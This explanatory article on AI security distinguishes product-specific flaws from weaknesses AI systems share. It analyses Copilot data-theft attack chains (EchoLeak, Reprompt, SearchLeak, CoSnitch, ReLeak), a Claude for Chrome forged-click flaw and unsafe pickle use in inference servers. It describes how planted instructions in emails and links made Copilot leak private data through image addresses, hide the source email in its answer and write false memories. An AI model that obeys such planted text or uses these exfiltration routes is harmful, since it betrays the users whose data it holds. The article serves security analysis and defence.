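# Attacks on single AI systems and attacks on weaknesses AI systems share

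## Two kinds of attack and how to tell them apart

An attack on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a deliberate attempt to make the system leak information, misread its input, stop working, or act for someone other than its owner or user. Some attacks exploit a mistake in one product, while others exploit a general property of machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Fixing the mistake stops the attacks that relied on it, but an attack on a general property tends to work again on the product's next version and on competitors' products.

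A shop's chatbot might show any visitor the orders of any customer because a developer left out the check on who is asking. The shop can stop this attack by adding the check, and no other shop needs to do anything. Other attacks exploit a weakness that many systems share. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an experiment in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and an image-recognition model misread them (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). No programmer had made an error that a patch could correct. The model may have misread the signs because such models rely on image features that people do not use. Models from other makers learn in much the same way, so the same kind of trick can work on them.

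### The parts of a deployed system

The model is only one part of what a customer buys. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), separates the training environment, where developers fit the model to data, from the operation environment, where an application feeds inputs to the finished model and uses its outputs. An attacker can target the training data, the model, the software around it, the tools it can use or its permissions.

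Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment on a medical dataset for predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Researchers introduced malicious samples at a rate of 8 percent, and the dose changed by about 75 percent for half the patients. A poisoned model can also behave normally until its input contains a signal the attacker chose in advance.

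After training, attackers work through the model's inputs. An adversarial example is an input, such as the road sign with stickers, that someone has altered slightly to make a model misread it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse. Attackers can also use repeated queries to learn which records were in the training data, or to learn enough about the model to copy it. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention a credit-risk model that researchers copied with 1,150 queries in ten minutes.

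The surrounding software assembles the prompt, fetches documents, loads the model file and displays the answer, and it fails in the same ways as other software. A model file from an untrustworthy source may run hidden code when someone loads it. If an application passes a model's answer straight into a web page or a command without a human check, anyone who can steer the answer gains some control over the page or the machine. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) point out in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that an attacker could also tamper with an operator's benchmark data to make a model seem to be getting worse when it isn't, causing the operator to waste money retraining it.

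Tools matter most for agents, which are language models that can use tools and take actions, such as reading email or running code. These tools bring in text from strangers, which makes indirect prompt injection possible. In this attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads for its user, such as a web page or an email, and the system obeys them. For example, an email assistant might forward private messages to the attacker. The victim is often the user, who made an ordinary request.

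A system's permissions determine how much damage an attack can do. An assistant that can read a calendar but cannot send data out cannot mail the calendar to a thief, whatever instructions it receives. Containment means setting such limits outside the model to restrict what it can access or do if it is fooled. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume prompt injection will happen wherever a model reads untrusted text, because current defences do not stop every technique.

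An attack on one part of an AI system can also affect another. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites work in which poisoned training data made a model more likely to reveal who was in that data.

### Three definitions

A system-specific flaw is a fault in how a company built or configured one product, and repairing that product removes it. The shop's missing check is an example.

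A shared-component flaw is a fault in code, a protocol, a dataset or a base model that many products use. Removing it means repairing the source and every copy. In 2018, for example, the CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities listed a memory error in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. An error like this stays in every product that includes the affected version until someone updates the product.

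A shared weakness is a property of how models learn or follow instructions that leaves many independently built systems open to the same kind of attack. The road-sign result reflects one such weakness. Another is that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, which Vassilev and colleagues think underlies many of the security problems in language model applications. A sentence in a web page and a sentence from the user arrive as the same sort of text, and the model can't reliably treat one as a command and the other as content. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs commands that someone typed into a form. Database programmers can reliably prevent that attack by sending the command and the data separately, but ordinary language models offer no such separation.

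The distinction between the two kinds of attack still holds under the third definition, because somebody can find and replace the faulty part in a shared-component flaw, just as with a product flaw. A shared-component flaw resembles a shared weakness only in how widely it spreads, but the two are easy to confuse when the component is a base model. If ten products run on one base model and all fail in the same way, the failures are only one piece of evidence about models in general.

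Spring and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, sort faults in conventional software into four similar levels of abstraction. At the lowest level, configuration, an administrator has set up sound software badly. An implementation fault is in a product's code. A protocol fault affects every program that implements the protocol, and an algorithm fault affects everything that relies on the algorithm. System-specific flaws belong to the lower two levels, unless the faulty code is a library that others reuse. Shared weaknesses belong to the upper two, where security teams have little practice. Spring and colleagues date the last notable algorithm fault outside machine learning to about 2008, when attacks on the MD5 cryptographic function became practical.

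### Three tests for a reported attack

Published attacks are rarely labeled as one kind or the other. Three questions help to tell them apart. These questions are an unofficial working method for comparing cases.

1. Does the attack survive a change of model?
2. Does it survive a change of the surrounding software?
3. What would a repair have to alter?

In one test, an investigator keeps the application but replaces the model with one that another company trained on its own data. In the other, the investigator keeps the model and replaces the application. Together, the results narrow down where the fault lies.

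| Works after a change of model | Works after a change of software | Likely place of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The product's own code, settings or permissions, or a library it uses |
| No | Yes | One model or its training data, or a shared weakness that this exact input reaches in one model only |
| Yes | Yes | A property that the models have in common |
| No | No | The way one model and one application work together |

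The results mean little unless the replacement application and model are independent of the originals. Two applications may include the same faulty library, and two models with different names may descend from one base model. In either case, an attack can still work after both replacements even though it exploits a flaw in a shared component.

Many of the remaining cases can be classified by the repair they need. If a company can end the attack by editing its own code or settings, the flaw is system-specific. If the maintainer of a library has to publish a new version and every user has to install it, the flaw is in a shared component. Neither repair fixes a shared weakness, which would require developers to change how models learn or take in instructions. Until they can do that, they can only make the attack harder or contain its effects.

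Many real attacks combine the two kinds. Suppose an assistant reads incoming email and can write to any address without asking the user. An attacker plants an instruction in a message, and the assistant sends private files to a stranger. If the assistant used another company's model, the same instruction or a reworded one might well succeed. If the application asked the user before sending anything to a new address, the theft would stop, but the model would still follow the planted instruction and might, for example, give the user a false summary of the message. The attack uses a shared weakness to make the model follow the instruction and a system-specific flaw to send the files out. The data-theft flaws that researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant also combine the two. It makes sense to apply the tests to each step of such an attack separately, because a vendor that fixes only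 the system-specific flaw can truthfully announce that it has fixed the reported attack, even though the model may be as vulnerable to planted instructions as before.

### Measuring success and transfer

Two ratios recur in the evidence. The attack success rate is

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts, under stated conditions.

Transfer is the success of an attack found on one model when someone uses it unchanged on another. The transfer rate from model A to model B is

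transfer rate = attacks that work on both A and B ÷ attacks that work on A.

In an invented example, a tester writes 200 attack prompts for model A, and 80 work, so the attack success rate on A is 40 percent. The tester then sends those 80 prompts, unchanged, to model B. Twelve work, so the transfer rate from A to B is 12 ÷ 80, or 15 percent. (Dividing by all 200 prompts would give 6 percent, a different quantity that is easy to confuse with the transfer rate.) Finally, the tester writes 200 new prompts for model B, and 70 work, a success rate of 35 percent.

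The last figure shows that the same kind of attack works on both models at nearly the same rate, but the wording that works on one seldom works on the other. The 15 percent alone could therefore make B look fairly safe and the weakness look specific to A. A shared weakness can exist even where one exact attack does not transfer, so the change-of-model test needs two versions, one with the original attack and one in which the attacker may adapt it to the new model. High transfer is stronger evidence for a shared weakness than low transfer is against one. When an unchanged attack works on models that separate teams built from separate data, as altered images often do between image classifiers, the natural explanation is a property the models share.

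A universal attack works on many inputs, tasks or models with little or no change. Researchers often use the word more narrowly. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack universal if it works on one model across a range of separate queries, and transferable if it also affects other models. By that definition, a prompt that got one model to discuss a hundred forbidden topics would be universal even if it failed on every other model.

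The formula for the success rate includes the phrase "under stated conditions" because the conditions can change the rate greatly. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. A report could honestly give either number, depending on whether it counts single attempts or attackers who each make 50 attempts. The rate also depends on what the tester counts as success and how much the attacker knows about the system.

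### How NIST sorts attacks

NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev and colleagues, March 2025) classifies attacks by five features: the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The system is either predictive AI, which assigns labels or estimates numbers, or generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The attack takes place during training or deployment. The attacker's goal may be to disrupt the service, to make the system produce wrong results, or to obtain private information. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce. Capabilities are what the attacker controls, such as some of the training data, the model's internal parameters, or a web page that the model will later read. Knowledge ranges from white-box attacks, in which the attacker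 knows the system fully, to black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about its inner workings.

The distinction between product flaws and shared weaknesses is independent of all five. Data poisoning, for example, can exploit a system-specific flaw, as when one company trains its chatbot on messages from strangers and forgets to screen them. It can exploit a flaw in a shared component, as when somebody corrupts a public dataset that dozens of developers download. It can also exploit a shared weakness, if models that learn from large amounts of web text prove sensitive to a small number of planted documents, whoever trains them. The stage of the attack and the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge could be the same in all three cases, but the repairs have almost nothing in common. Conversely, one weakness, the single channel for data and instructions, appears in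 the taxonomy under disruption, wrong results and loss of privacy.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues omits a large class of product flaws. It covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. It leaves ordinary cyberattacks, including attacks on the platforms where AI systems run, to conventional taxonomies, so it would not include the shop's missing check.

Other researchers have classified attacks differently. Kiribuchi and colleagues object that NIST's categories overlap, with model poisoning under three separate identifiers, and they group attacks into eleven types by technical method. Siva Kumar and colleagues came closer to the distinction used here in 2019 by asking whether an attacker breaks the usual rules of access. In seven attacks on their list, including altered inputs and poisoning, the attacker breaks no rules and only sends the system material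 that anyone could send. In four others, including tampering with a model during download and exploiting faulty software dependencies, the attacker does break them. An attack that breaks no access rule gives conventional security tools little to detect, and it often indicates a shared weakness. It doesn't always, because the list counts poisoning as this kind of attack even when the cause is one company's carelessness.

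### What a CVE records

When a security researcher finds a flaw in a product, it usually gets a public entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. The nonprofit MITRE manages the program and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, oversees it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Software companies and other approved bodies assign the CVE identifiers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit. Each record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and link to a public source. It should also list the versions that contain a fix.

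That format suits the shop's chatbot well. It also works for shared components, because the rules require a single identifier when several products are vulnerable through the same code. It works badly for a weakness shared by independently built models. Two hundred such models open to the same kind of attack would share no faulty code, so the rules would recommend separate identifiers. That would create two hundred records for one problem, probably with no fixed version to list in any of them.

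The rules forbid the bodies that assign identifiers from basing their decisions solely on the type of technology, and they list artificial intelligence as an example. But they also advise against treating a way around an inherently imperfect detection technique as a vulnerability, which could apply to many jailbreaks that get past a safety filter.

Spring and colleagues considered the opposite policy, assigning CVE identifiers to flaws in learning algorithms, as a thought experiment. They concluded that the written guidance of the time left room for it, and there was a precedent in the entry for the broken MD5 function. They also thought common identifiers might get machine-learning researchers and security teams talking to each other. The difficulty comes after an identifier is assigned, because vulnerability management assumes that somebody is responsible for a fix. Their own institute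 had already met this problem when its CERT Coordination Center reported that classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method, are open to arbitrary misclassification. The center's published note has an internal number but no CVE identifier.

Companies mostly do not use CVE identifiers for flaws in models themselves. OpenAI (2025) assigns them for flaws in software that it distributes, but its policy excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour. It also generally assigns none for faults on its own servers, so even a repairable product flaw may have no CVE entry. NVIDIA argues that identifiers usually belong to the frameworks and applications that load a model. A working group that reported to the CVE Board likewise found that most issues arise in applications of models. That finding fairly describes problems that have an owner and a repair, which are the ones the CVE catalogue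 exists to track.

As a result, the public record contains few flaws in machine-learning models. The catalogue held about 140,000 vulnerabilities by August 2020, but *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a study of the field's legal and security problems, found only one entry about such a flaw two years later. Even that entry concerned a named product, a Proofpoint email product whose spam filter an attacker could learn to evade by first copying the filter's model. Specialist catalogues have not filled the gap. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 incident reports in the public pages of AVID, an open database for AI flaws.

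CVE identifiers also influence which weaknesses people fix. Scanning tools match installed software against CVE entries, and Spring and colleagues note that when US rules tell civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" in practice means those with a CVE identifier. A weakness without an identifier can therefore be missing from every repair list even if every researcher in the field knows about it.

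## Five data-theft flaws in Microsoft Copilot, 2025 to 2026

Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers published five named attacks that made Microsoft's Copilot assistant pass private data to a stranger. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product, which can search an employee's mail, files and chats. Reprompt and CoSnitch worked on Copilot Personal, the consumer product. Microsoft repaired each flaw by the day its finders published the details.

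Aim Security's research team found EchoLeak, which Ravia (2025) describes in detail in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The security company Cato Networks bought Aim in September 2025, and the same team, now called Cato AI Labs, later found the three attacks that Simonovich (2026) announced in *ReLeak*. Varonis, a data-security company, found the other three flaws and described them in *Reprompt*, *SearchLeak* and *CoSnitch* (all 2026).

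| Flaw and month of publication | Product | How hostile text got in | Data within reach | How data got out | What Microsoft repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), June 2025 | Business | An unopened email from any sender | Chat history, mail, files and Teams messages | An image address that a Teams service opened | The chain, in May 2025 |
| Reprompt, January 2026 | Consumer | A link to Copilot with a request inside it | Name, location and past chats | Copilot's own web-page reader | The chain, on 13 January 2026 |
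| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), June 2026 | Business | A link to Copilot's search page with a request inside it | Mail, calendar and indexed files | An image address that Bing opened | The chain, by 4 June 2026 |
| CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), August 2026 | Consumer | A link with a request inside it, or a web page that the user asked Copilot to summarise | Connected mail, files and calendars, past chats and stored memory | Copilot's own web-page reader | The chain, on 18 August 2026, by an undisclosed change |
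| ReLeak (CVE-2026-78501, CVE-2026-124132 and CVE-2026-124115), December 2026 | Business | An unopened email | Whatever the employee could open | Code that Copilot ran, files it created, or an image address that Bing opened | Code running on 17 September, created files on 11 November and Bing images on 15 November 2026 |

### EchoLeak, link by link

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's question by first searching their mailbox, files, Teams chats and internal sites for relevant passages. It then gives those passages and the question to a language model, which was OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time, according to Ravia. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could email an employee, and Copilot searched those emails too.

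EchoLeak started with an email containing planted instructions. Before text reached Copilot's main model, Microsoft screened it with a classifier, a model trained to spot such instructions. The classifier let the researchers' email through because it read like ordinary instructions to an employee. The employee didn't have to open the email. If they asked Copilot a question on a related subject, Copilot would retrieve the email and place it next to the company's own material. The researchers made this more likely by covering many common workplace subjects in one long email.

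The model then followed the email's instructions. It picked out the most sensitive material it had been given, put that material into a web address on the attacker's server, and did not mention the email in its answer.

Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. A link leaks data only when it is opened, so the attack still needed the employee to click. The researchers removed that step by having the model present the address as an image. Browsers request images automatically, and the request carries the full address, including any data it contains.

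The one remaining defence was a list in Copilot's page of the sites from which the browser could load images. The list included several Microsoft services but not the attacker's server. The researchers first found a SharePoint service that would fetch an outside address, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation. They then found a Teams service that needed no invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, Teams requested it from the attacker's server, and the stolen data appeared in that server's log.

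The three tests from the previous section apply to each link. Ravia does not describe testing EchoLeak on another model or product, so the answers below are inferences from how each link works.

| Link | Does it survive a change of model? | Does it survive a change of software? | What would a repair alter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier passes the email | Yes | Not necessarily, since another product may screen text differently | The classifier |
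| Copilot puts outside email next to private files | Yes | Only if the new product does the same | The rules for retrieving text |
| The model obeys the email | Probably, perhaps after rewording | Yes | How models take in instructions |
| The filter misses a link | Yes | No | The filter's code |
| The browser loads the image | Yes | Only if the new product loads images automatically | The display of answers |
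| A trusted service fetches the outside address | Yes | No | The service or the list of allowed sites |

Only the model's obedience to the attacker's instructions is a weakness that AI systems share. Microsoft itself could change every other step in the attack chain, and a working fix to any one of them would have stopped this theft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack, mentions two reported changes. Microsoft began stripping some links and images out of incoming outside content, and it introduced options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain contexts. With the second change, Copilot may miss an outside message that the employee needs.

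The classifier is the hardest link to categorize as a flaw in one system or a weakness that AI systems share. It is part of Microsoft's product, and Microsoft can retrain it. But it has to distinguish instructions for people from instructions for a machine, and workplace email is full of legitimate instructions for people. Training it on the EchoLeak email would help against that email and others like it, but an attacker could still try different wording.

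There is evidence that models in other AI systems can be attacked in the same way as Copilot's. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about such attacks, called EchoLeak an extended variant of thefts already seen in a dozen products. He expects data theft wherever a system combines private data, an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Researchers have also used a public contest to measure how often planted instructions work on different companies' models.

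Ravia proposes a narrower name for the central fault, "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source gets the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares this to stack overflows, a memory error that engineers built a specific guard against once they had singled it out. The comparison may be too hopeful, because a guard against stack overflows can check a fixed value in memory, while a filter for scope violations must still interpret language to work out what a sentence refers to. Reddy and Gujral would mark text from outside and instruct the model never to take commands from it, but this relies on the model to follow that instruction. Other designs, such as CaMeL, put the limits outside the model.

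### The later attacks

Reprompt used a different route, a link containing a request. When a signed-in user clicked the link, Copilot Personal ran the request as if the user had typed it. Even a model that could perfectly separate its user's commands from other text would have obeyed, because the application presented someone else's words as the user's own. This entry point was therefore a product flaw. Varonis notes that other researchers had already examined the same link feature in ChatGPT and Perplexity. So several companies had made the same design choice, though each could reverse it in its own code.

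The rest of Reprompt did depend on outside text. Copilot could fetch web pages, and its safeguard against leaking personal data applied only to the first fetch, so repeating the fetch bypassed it. The attacker's server replied with further instructions, which Copilot followed. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers obtained the target's name, location and details of events from the chat history, and that the theft continued after the user closed the chat.

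Varonis then found SearchLeak, a flaw that let the same kind of link work on the business product's search page despite the extra safeguards there. Copilot made images in its answers harmless only after it had finished writing, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already requested the image. As in EchoLeak, the list of allowed sites blocked a direct request to the attacker's server, but a Microsoft service on the list, in this case Bing's image search, passed the request along.

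According to Varonis, SearchLeak needed all three of the weaknesses it chained together. Two of them, the badly timed clean-up and the Bing service that fetches outside addresses, are old kinds of web bug, and the attacker could reach them only because Copilot accepted the request in the link. Ravia had published the list of allowed sites, including Bing, a year earlier. Microsoft appears to have closed the Teams route in 2025 without closing off every other service on the list that would fetch an outside address.

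By the time Varonis published CoSnitch, an ordinary link to the consumer product only filled in the text box and waited for the user to press Enter. But an undocumented setting still made the request run automatically. Varonis learned of this setting by questioning Copilot, which revealed it while explaining why such an attack was impossible. The request could then read any account the user had connected, such as Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar. In one test, it retrieved a password from the body of an email.

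Another part of CoSnitch worked without sending any data out. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, hidden text on that page could add an entry to Copilot's permanent memory, which influences every later conversation. The entry stays until the user finds and deletes it, even if they change their password. The researchers used this to plant a false note that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. The attack combined the shared weakness with a product flaw, since Copilot let text from a web page change its memory without asking the user.

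ReLeak again used an unopened email, and Microsoft's defences against planted instructions blocked none of its three attack chains. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes three ways the attack sent data out. In the first, Copilot again produced an image address that Bing opened. In the second, it saved a document containing a link, which Microsoft's background software later followed. In the third, Copilot ran code that sent the data directly to an outside server.

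In *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) writes that in the attack using saved documents, data left Microsoft's servers one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. The code ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, has no network traffic in or out. Antipov also reports that the researchers directed AI agents to help find the weak points. The agents generated test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. If agents can do much of this work, attackers and researchers will both need less effort to look for a new way to get data out after each repair.

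### Scores, repair times and victims

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. Microsoft scores flaws in its own products, and NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), may add its own score. Microsoft's score was higher than NIST's for one of the two flaws EchoLeak and SearchLeak, and lower for the other.

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), while Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists an NVD score of 7.5. Microsoft judged that the attack could affect systems beyond the faulty component and could alter some data, but the NVD's analysts disagreed on both points.

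Microsoft rated SearchLeak only 6.5, and the NVD rated it 7.5. The change log in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that the ratings differ because Microsoft counted the victim's click as a condition of the attack, while the NVD recorded on 8 June 2026 that no user action was necessary. The NVD's ratings for EchoLeak and SearchLeak are therefore identical in every component, although only SearchLeak needed a click. Microsoft's rating agrees better with Varonis's own account, in which the attack starts with a click. Microsoft also labelled SearchLeak "critical" on its separate severity scale, although 6.5 counts as medium under CVSS.

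Microsoft gave CoSnitch a score of 8.8, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24301* (2026), and the NVD had not analysed it by early September 2026. Antipov reports that the score for ReLeak's code-running flaw rose from 7.4 to 8.6 after a review, but he could not confirm public scores for the other two ReLeak flaws. Varonis's account of Reprompt gives neither a score nor a CVE identifier.

Repairs took from a few weeks to eight months. Aim reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed the full fix in May. Varonis reported Reprompt on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 13 January 2026, according to BeyondMachines. CoSnitch took longest, from December 2025 to 18 August 2026. Cato sent Microsoft its ReLeak reports between 29 July and 20 August 2026, which means Microsoft fixed the code-running flaw within four to seven weeks and the Bing image flaw within about twelve to sixteen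 weeks.

Neither Microsoft nor the researchers who found the flaws know of any victims. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak, and ITdaily's *New Reprompt attack technique lets hackers abuse Microsoft Copilot sessions* reports no known abuse of Reprompt. Microsoft marked SearchLeak as not exploited. Varonis found no sign of attacks using CoSnitch, and Cato knew of none using ReLeak when it published its findings.

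Microsoft's statements carry more weight than those of the researchers who found the flaws, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and Microsoft can inspect the server records. Such a theft would still be hard to notice. Varonis points out that traffic from Copilot sending data out through its web-page reader looks the same as traffic from it fetching a page to summarise, and that a planted memory leaves no log entry that security tools would flag.

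Copilot has also had data-disclosure flaws beyond those in the five named attacks. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) records one in Copilot for Word with a score of 9.3, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-24307* (2026) records another in Microsoft 365 Copilot with the same score. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) records a third, in the business chat feature, with a score of 7.5.

### What the repairs changed

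Cato's researchers argued that "too little progress has been made" in the year after EchoLeak. They said Copilot still could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and that each new ability created another way for data to leak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial reason to say this. Ravia's article on EchoLeak also recommends Aim's own product against scope violations, and Varonis ends its reports with an invitation to a product demonstration. Microsoft's response supports these companies' technical findings, since it issued CVE identifiers for four of the five named attacks and fixed all five. Their broader claims about other companies' assistants need separate evidence.

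In its short notice for SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft says that it has "fully mitigated" the flaw, that customers need to do nothing, and that it published the notice for transparency. Microsoft classes the flaw as command injection, in which software fails to neutralise special characters or other elements in a command. That category fits a fault in a web page better than the model's part in these attacks, because an instruction in plain English may contain no special element to remove.

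Microsoft and Cato can both be right, because Microsoft describes one chain of faults and Cato describes the weakness that several chains used. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* goes further, claiming that EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak each got past protections that the previous fix was supposed to establish. The record doesn't support that for Reprompt, which affected a different product from EchoLeak. The best evidence that repairs were too narrow is that attacks repeatedly used trusted Microsoft services to carry data out. EchoLeak used Teams, SearchLeak used Bing, and ReLeak used Bing again through what Antipov calls a similar channel.

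The repairs were still worth making. Microsoft runs Copilot centrally, so each repair protected all customers without their having to install anything. Closing a route by which data could leave Copilot also limits the harm from undiscovered planted instructions that rely on the same route. The change to links in the consumer product forced attackers to find a hidden setting before they could run a request without the user's consent.

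More than a year after Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, an unopened email from outside could still direct the model. Microsoft has not published enough about its latest repairs to show whether that has changed. If outside email can still direct the model, Microsoft has to check whether each new feature that can open a web address, save a file or run code could let data out. Closing those routes does not protect a user from planted text that only changes the assistant's memory.

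## Ordinary software flaws: a forged click and copied server code

All five Copilot attacks needed the model to follow an attacker's instructions. Other flaws in AI products would be just as serious even if the model were perfect. In Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, a missing check let other software start tasks in the user's name. In the ShadowMQ case, several programs that run AI models on servers read messages in the same unsafe way, partly because their developers had copied code from one another.

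### The forged click

Claude for Chrome, also called Claude in Chrome, is a browser extension, a small program that adds features to a web browser. It can read pages and act on sites where the user is already signed in, such as Gmail. Many other extensions, such as ad blockers, have permission to change the pages a user visits. One extension isn't supposed to be able to command another, but it may be able to change a page the other trusts.

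In April 2026, the security company LayerX found that Claude for Chrome accepted instructions from any script running on claude.ai, Anthropic's website. Another extension could therefore tell Claude to do whatever the other extension's author wanted. LayerX called this flaw ClaudeBleed. Anthropic released a fix on 6 May that added approval steps, but CyberScoop reports that LayerX's researcher could still take control in some scenarios. Anthropic also stopped outside scripts from supplying their own text and limited them to nine tasks written into Claude for Chrome.

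The flaw reported in July concerned how those nine tasks start. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, explains that the extension waits for a click on a button on claude.ai and then opens the matching task. Browsers mark whether each click came from a real user or a script, but the extension never checked that mark. Any other extension that could run a script on claude.ai could forge the click and choose which task to open.

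Three of the nine tasks are practice exercises for new users, and three operate the DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow sites. The other three read the user's Gmail, their latest Google Doc with its comments, and their calendar. The attacker could not change the wording of any task. The Hacker News describes how an attacker could start the tasks that read this data, but not how the attacker would receive the results. Getting the data to the attacker was the hardest part of the Copilot thefts.

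Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated its severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the extension's default mode, where Claude asks before acting. In that mode, a forged click only brought up an approval box, which the user had to accept before Claude read anything. The rating was 9.6 if the user had switched on "Act without asking", because the task then ran without asking for approval.

Manifold also found that a setting in the web address of the extension's side panel could make the panel start with its permission checks off. Only the extension could create such an address, so outsiders could not use this directly. But if a future bug let them set the address, the forged click could bypass the approval step. A red banner warned the user only after the session had started.

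Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed both reports. It said the extension turned off the checks only for tasks that the user had already told it to run unattended. That answer would be reasonable if no outsider could reach the setting. Anthropic closed the click report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix".

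Anthropic's internal report on that fix was marked "resolved" before 9 June, but version 1.0.80, which Manifold checked on 7 July, still contained the faulty code. The Hacker News unpacked the same version and confirmed this. According to Manifold, one added line of code would have rejected forged clicks. By 14 July Anthropic had not released a patch or responded publicly, and The Hacker News found no CVE identifier for either problem.

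The extension left beta in late August. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) mentions the extension's built-in defences against prompt injection, but defences that look for hostile text would not stop a forged click, because Anthropic wrote the text of the task.

Manifold reproduced the flaws with the extension set to three Claude models. All three come from one company, but that hardly matters here because the extension accepts the click before any model is involved. The repair would change only the extension's code, so the flaw is system-specific. Manifold classified it as indirect prompt injection, using a list of risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. The label fits poorly because the attacker plants no instructions for the model to read. It could also lead a company to work on the model instead of repairing the extension.

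### Copied server code

Companies run language models on inference servers, which are programs that load a model, receive requests and return answers. A large model may be spread over several machines that exchange messages. To send data, one machine converts it into a string of bytes (serialization), and the receiving machine rebuilds it.

Some serialization formats, such as JSON, hold only plain data like numbers, text and lists. Pickle, a format built into the Python programming language, can rebuild more complicated objects by letting the message specify functions for the receiver to run. A hostile message can therefore run the sender's code on the receiving machine during loading, before the program has a finished object to inspect. Pickle is convenient between trusted machines, but no program should use it to load a message from an untrusted sender.

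Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports that the company's researchers found this mistake in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. The software received messages through ZeroMQ, a widely used messaging system, and used a convenience function that loads every incoming message as pickle data. It also left the connection open to the network without checking who was sending, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the server. An attacker could then steal the model or customers' prompts, break into other internal systems or mine cryptocurrency.

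The researchers then found nearly identical code in five other projects. The Hacker News (2025) listed the status of these projects that November. The table combines that list with Oligo's account.

| Project | Identifier | Repair by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer, unaffected engine the default |
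| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check that the sender holds a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None listed | None |
| SGLang | None listed | Incomplete fixes |

These repairs protect users to different degrees. Meta and Modular removed the dangerous format. NVIDIA's check keeps strangers out only while the key stays secret. Oligo describes vLLM as fixed, but MITRE's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) records that the maintainers decided not to repair the old engine. They said the repair would be "fairly invasive", the old engine was already off by default, and the flaw affected only an uncommon multi-machine setup. They advised anyone using that setup to keep it on a secure network. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, a later entry in a database of open-source flaws, lists the flaw as fixed in version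 0.10.0.

In 2026, Orca Security reported more unsafe uses of pickle in SGLang, two of which let a stranger run code on servers that exposed certain features to the network. The maintainers had not responded when Orca published. The vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC later listed version 0.5.10 as the fix. It then published notices about another pickle flaw in SGLang's image and video features and one in its backup system. When each notice came out, no patch was available and the maintainers had not replied.

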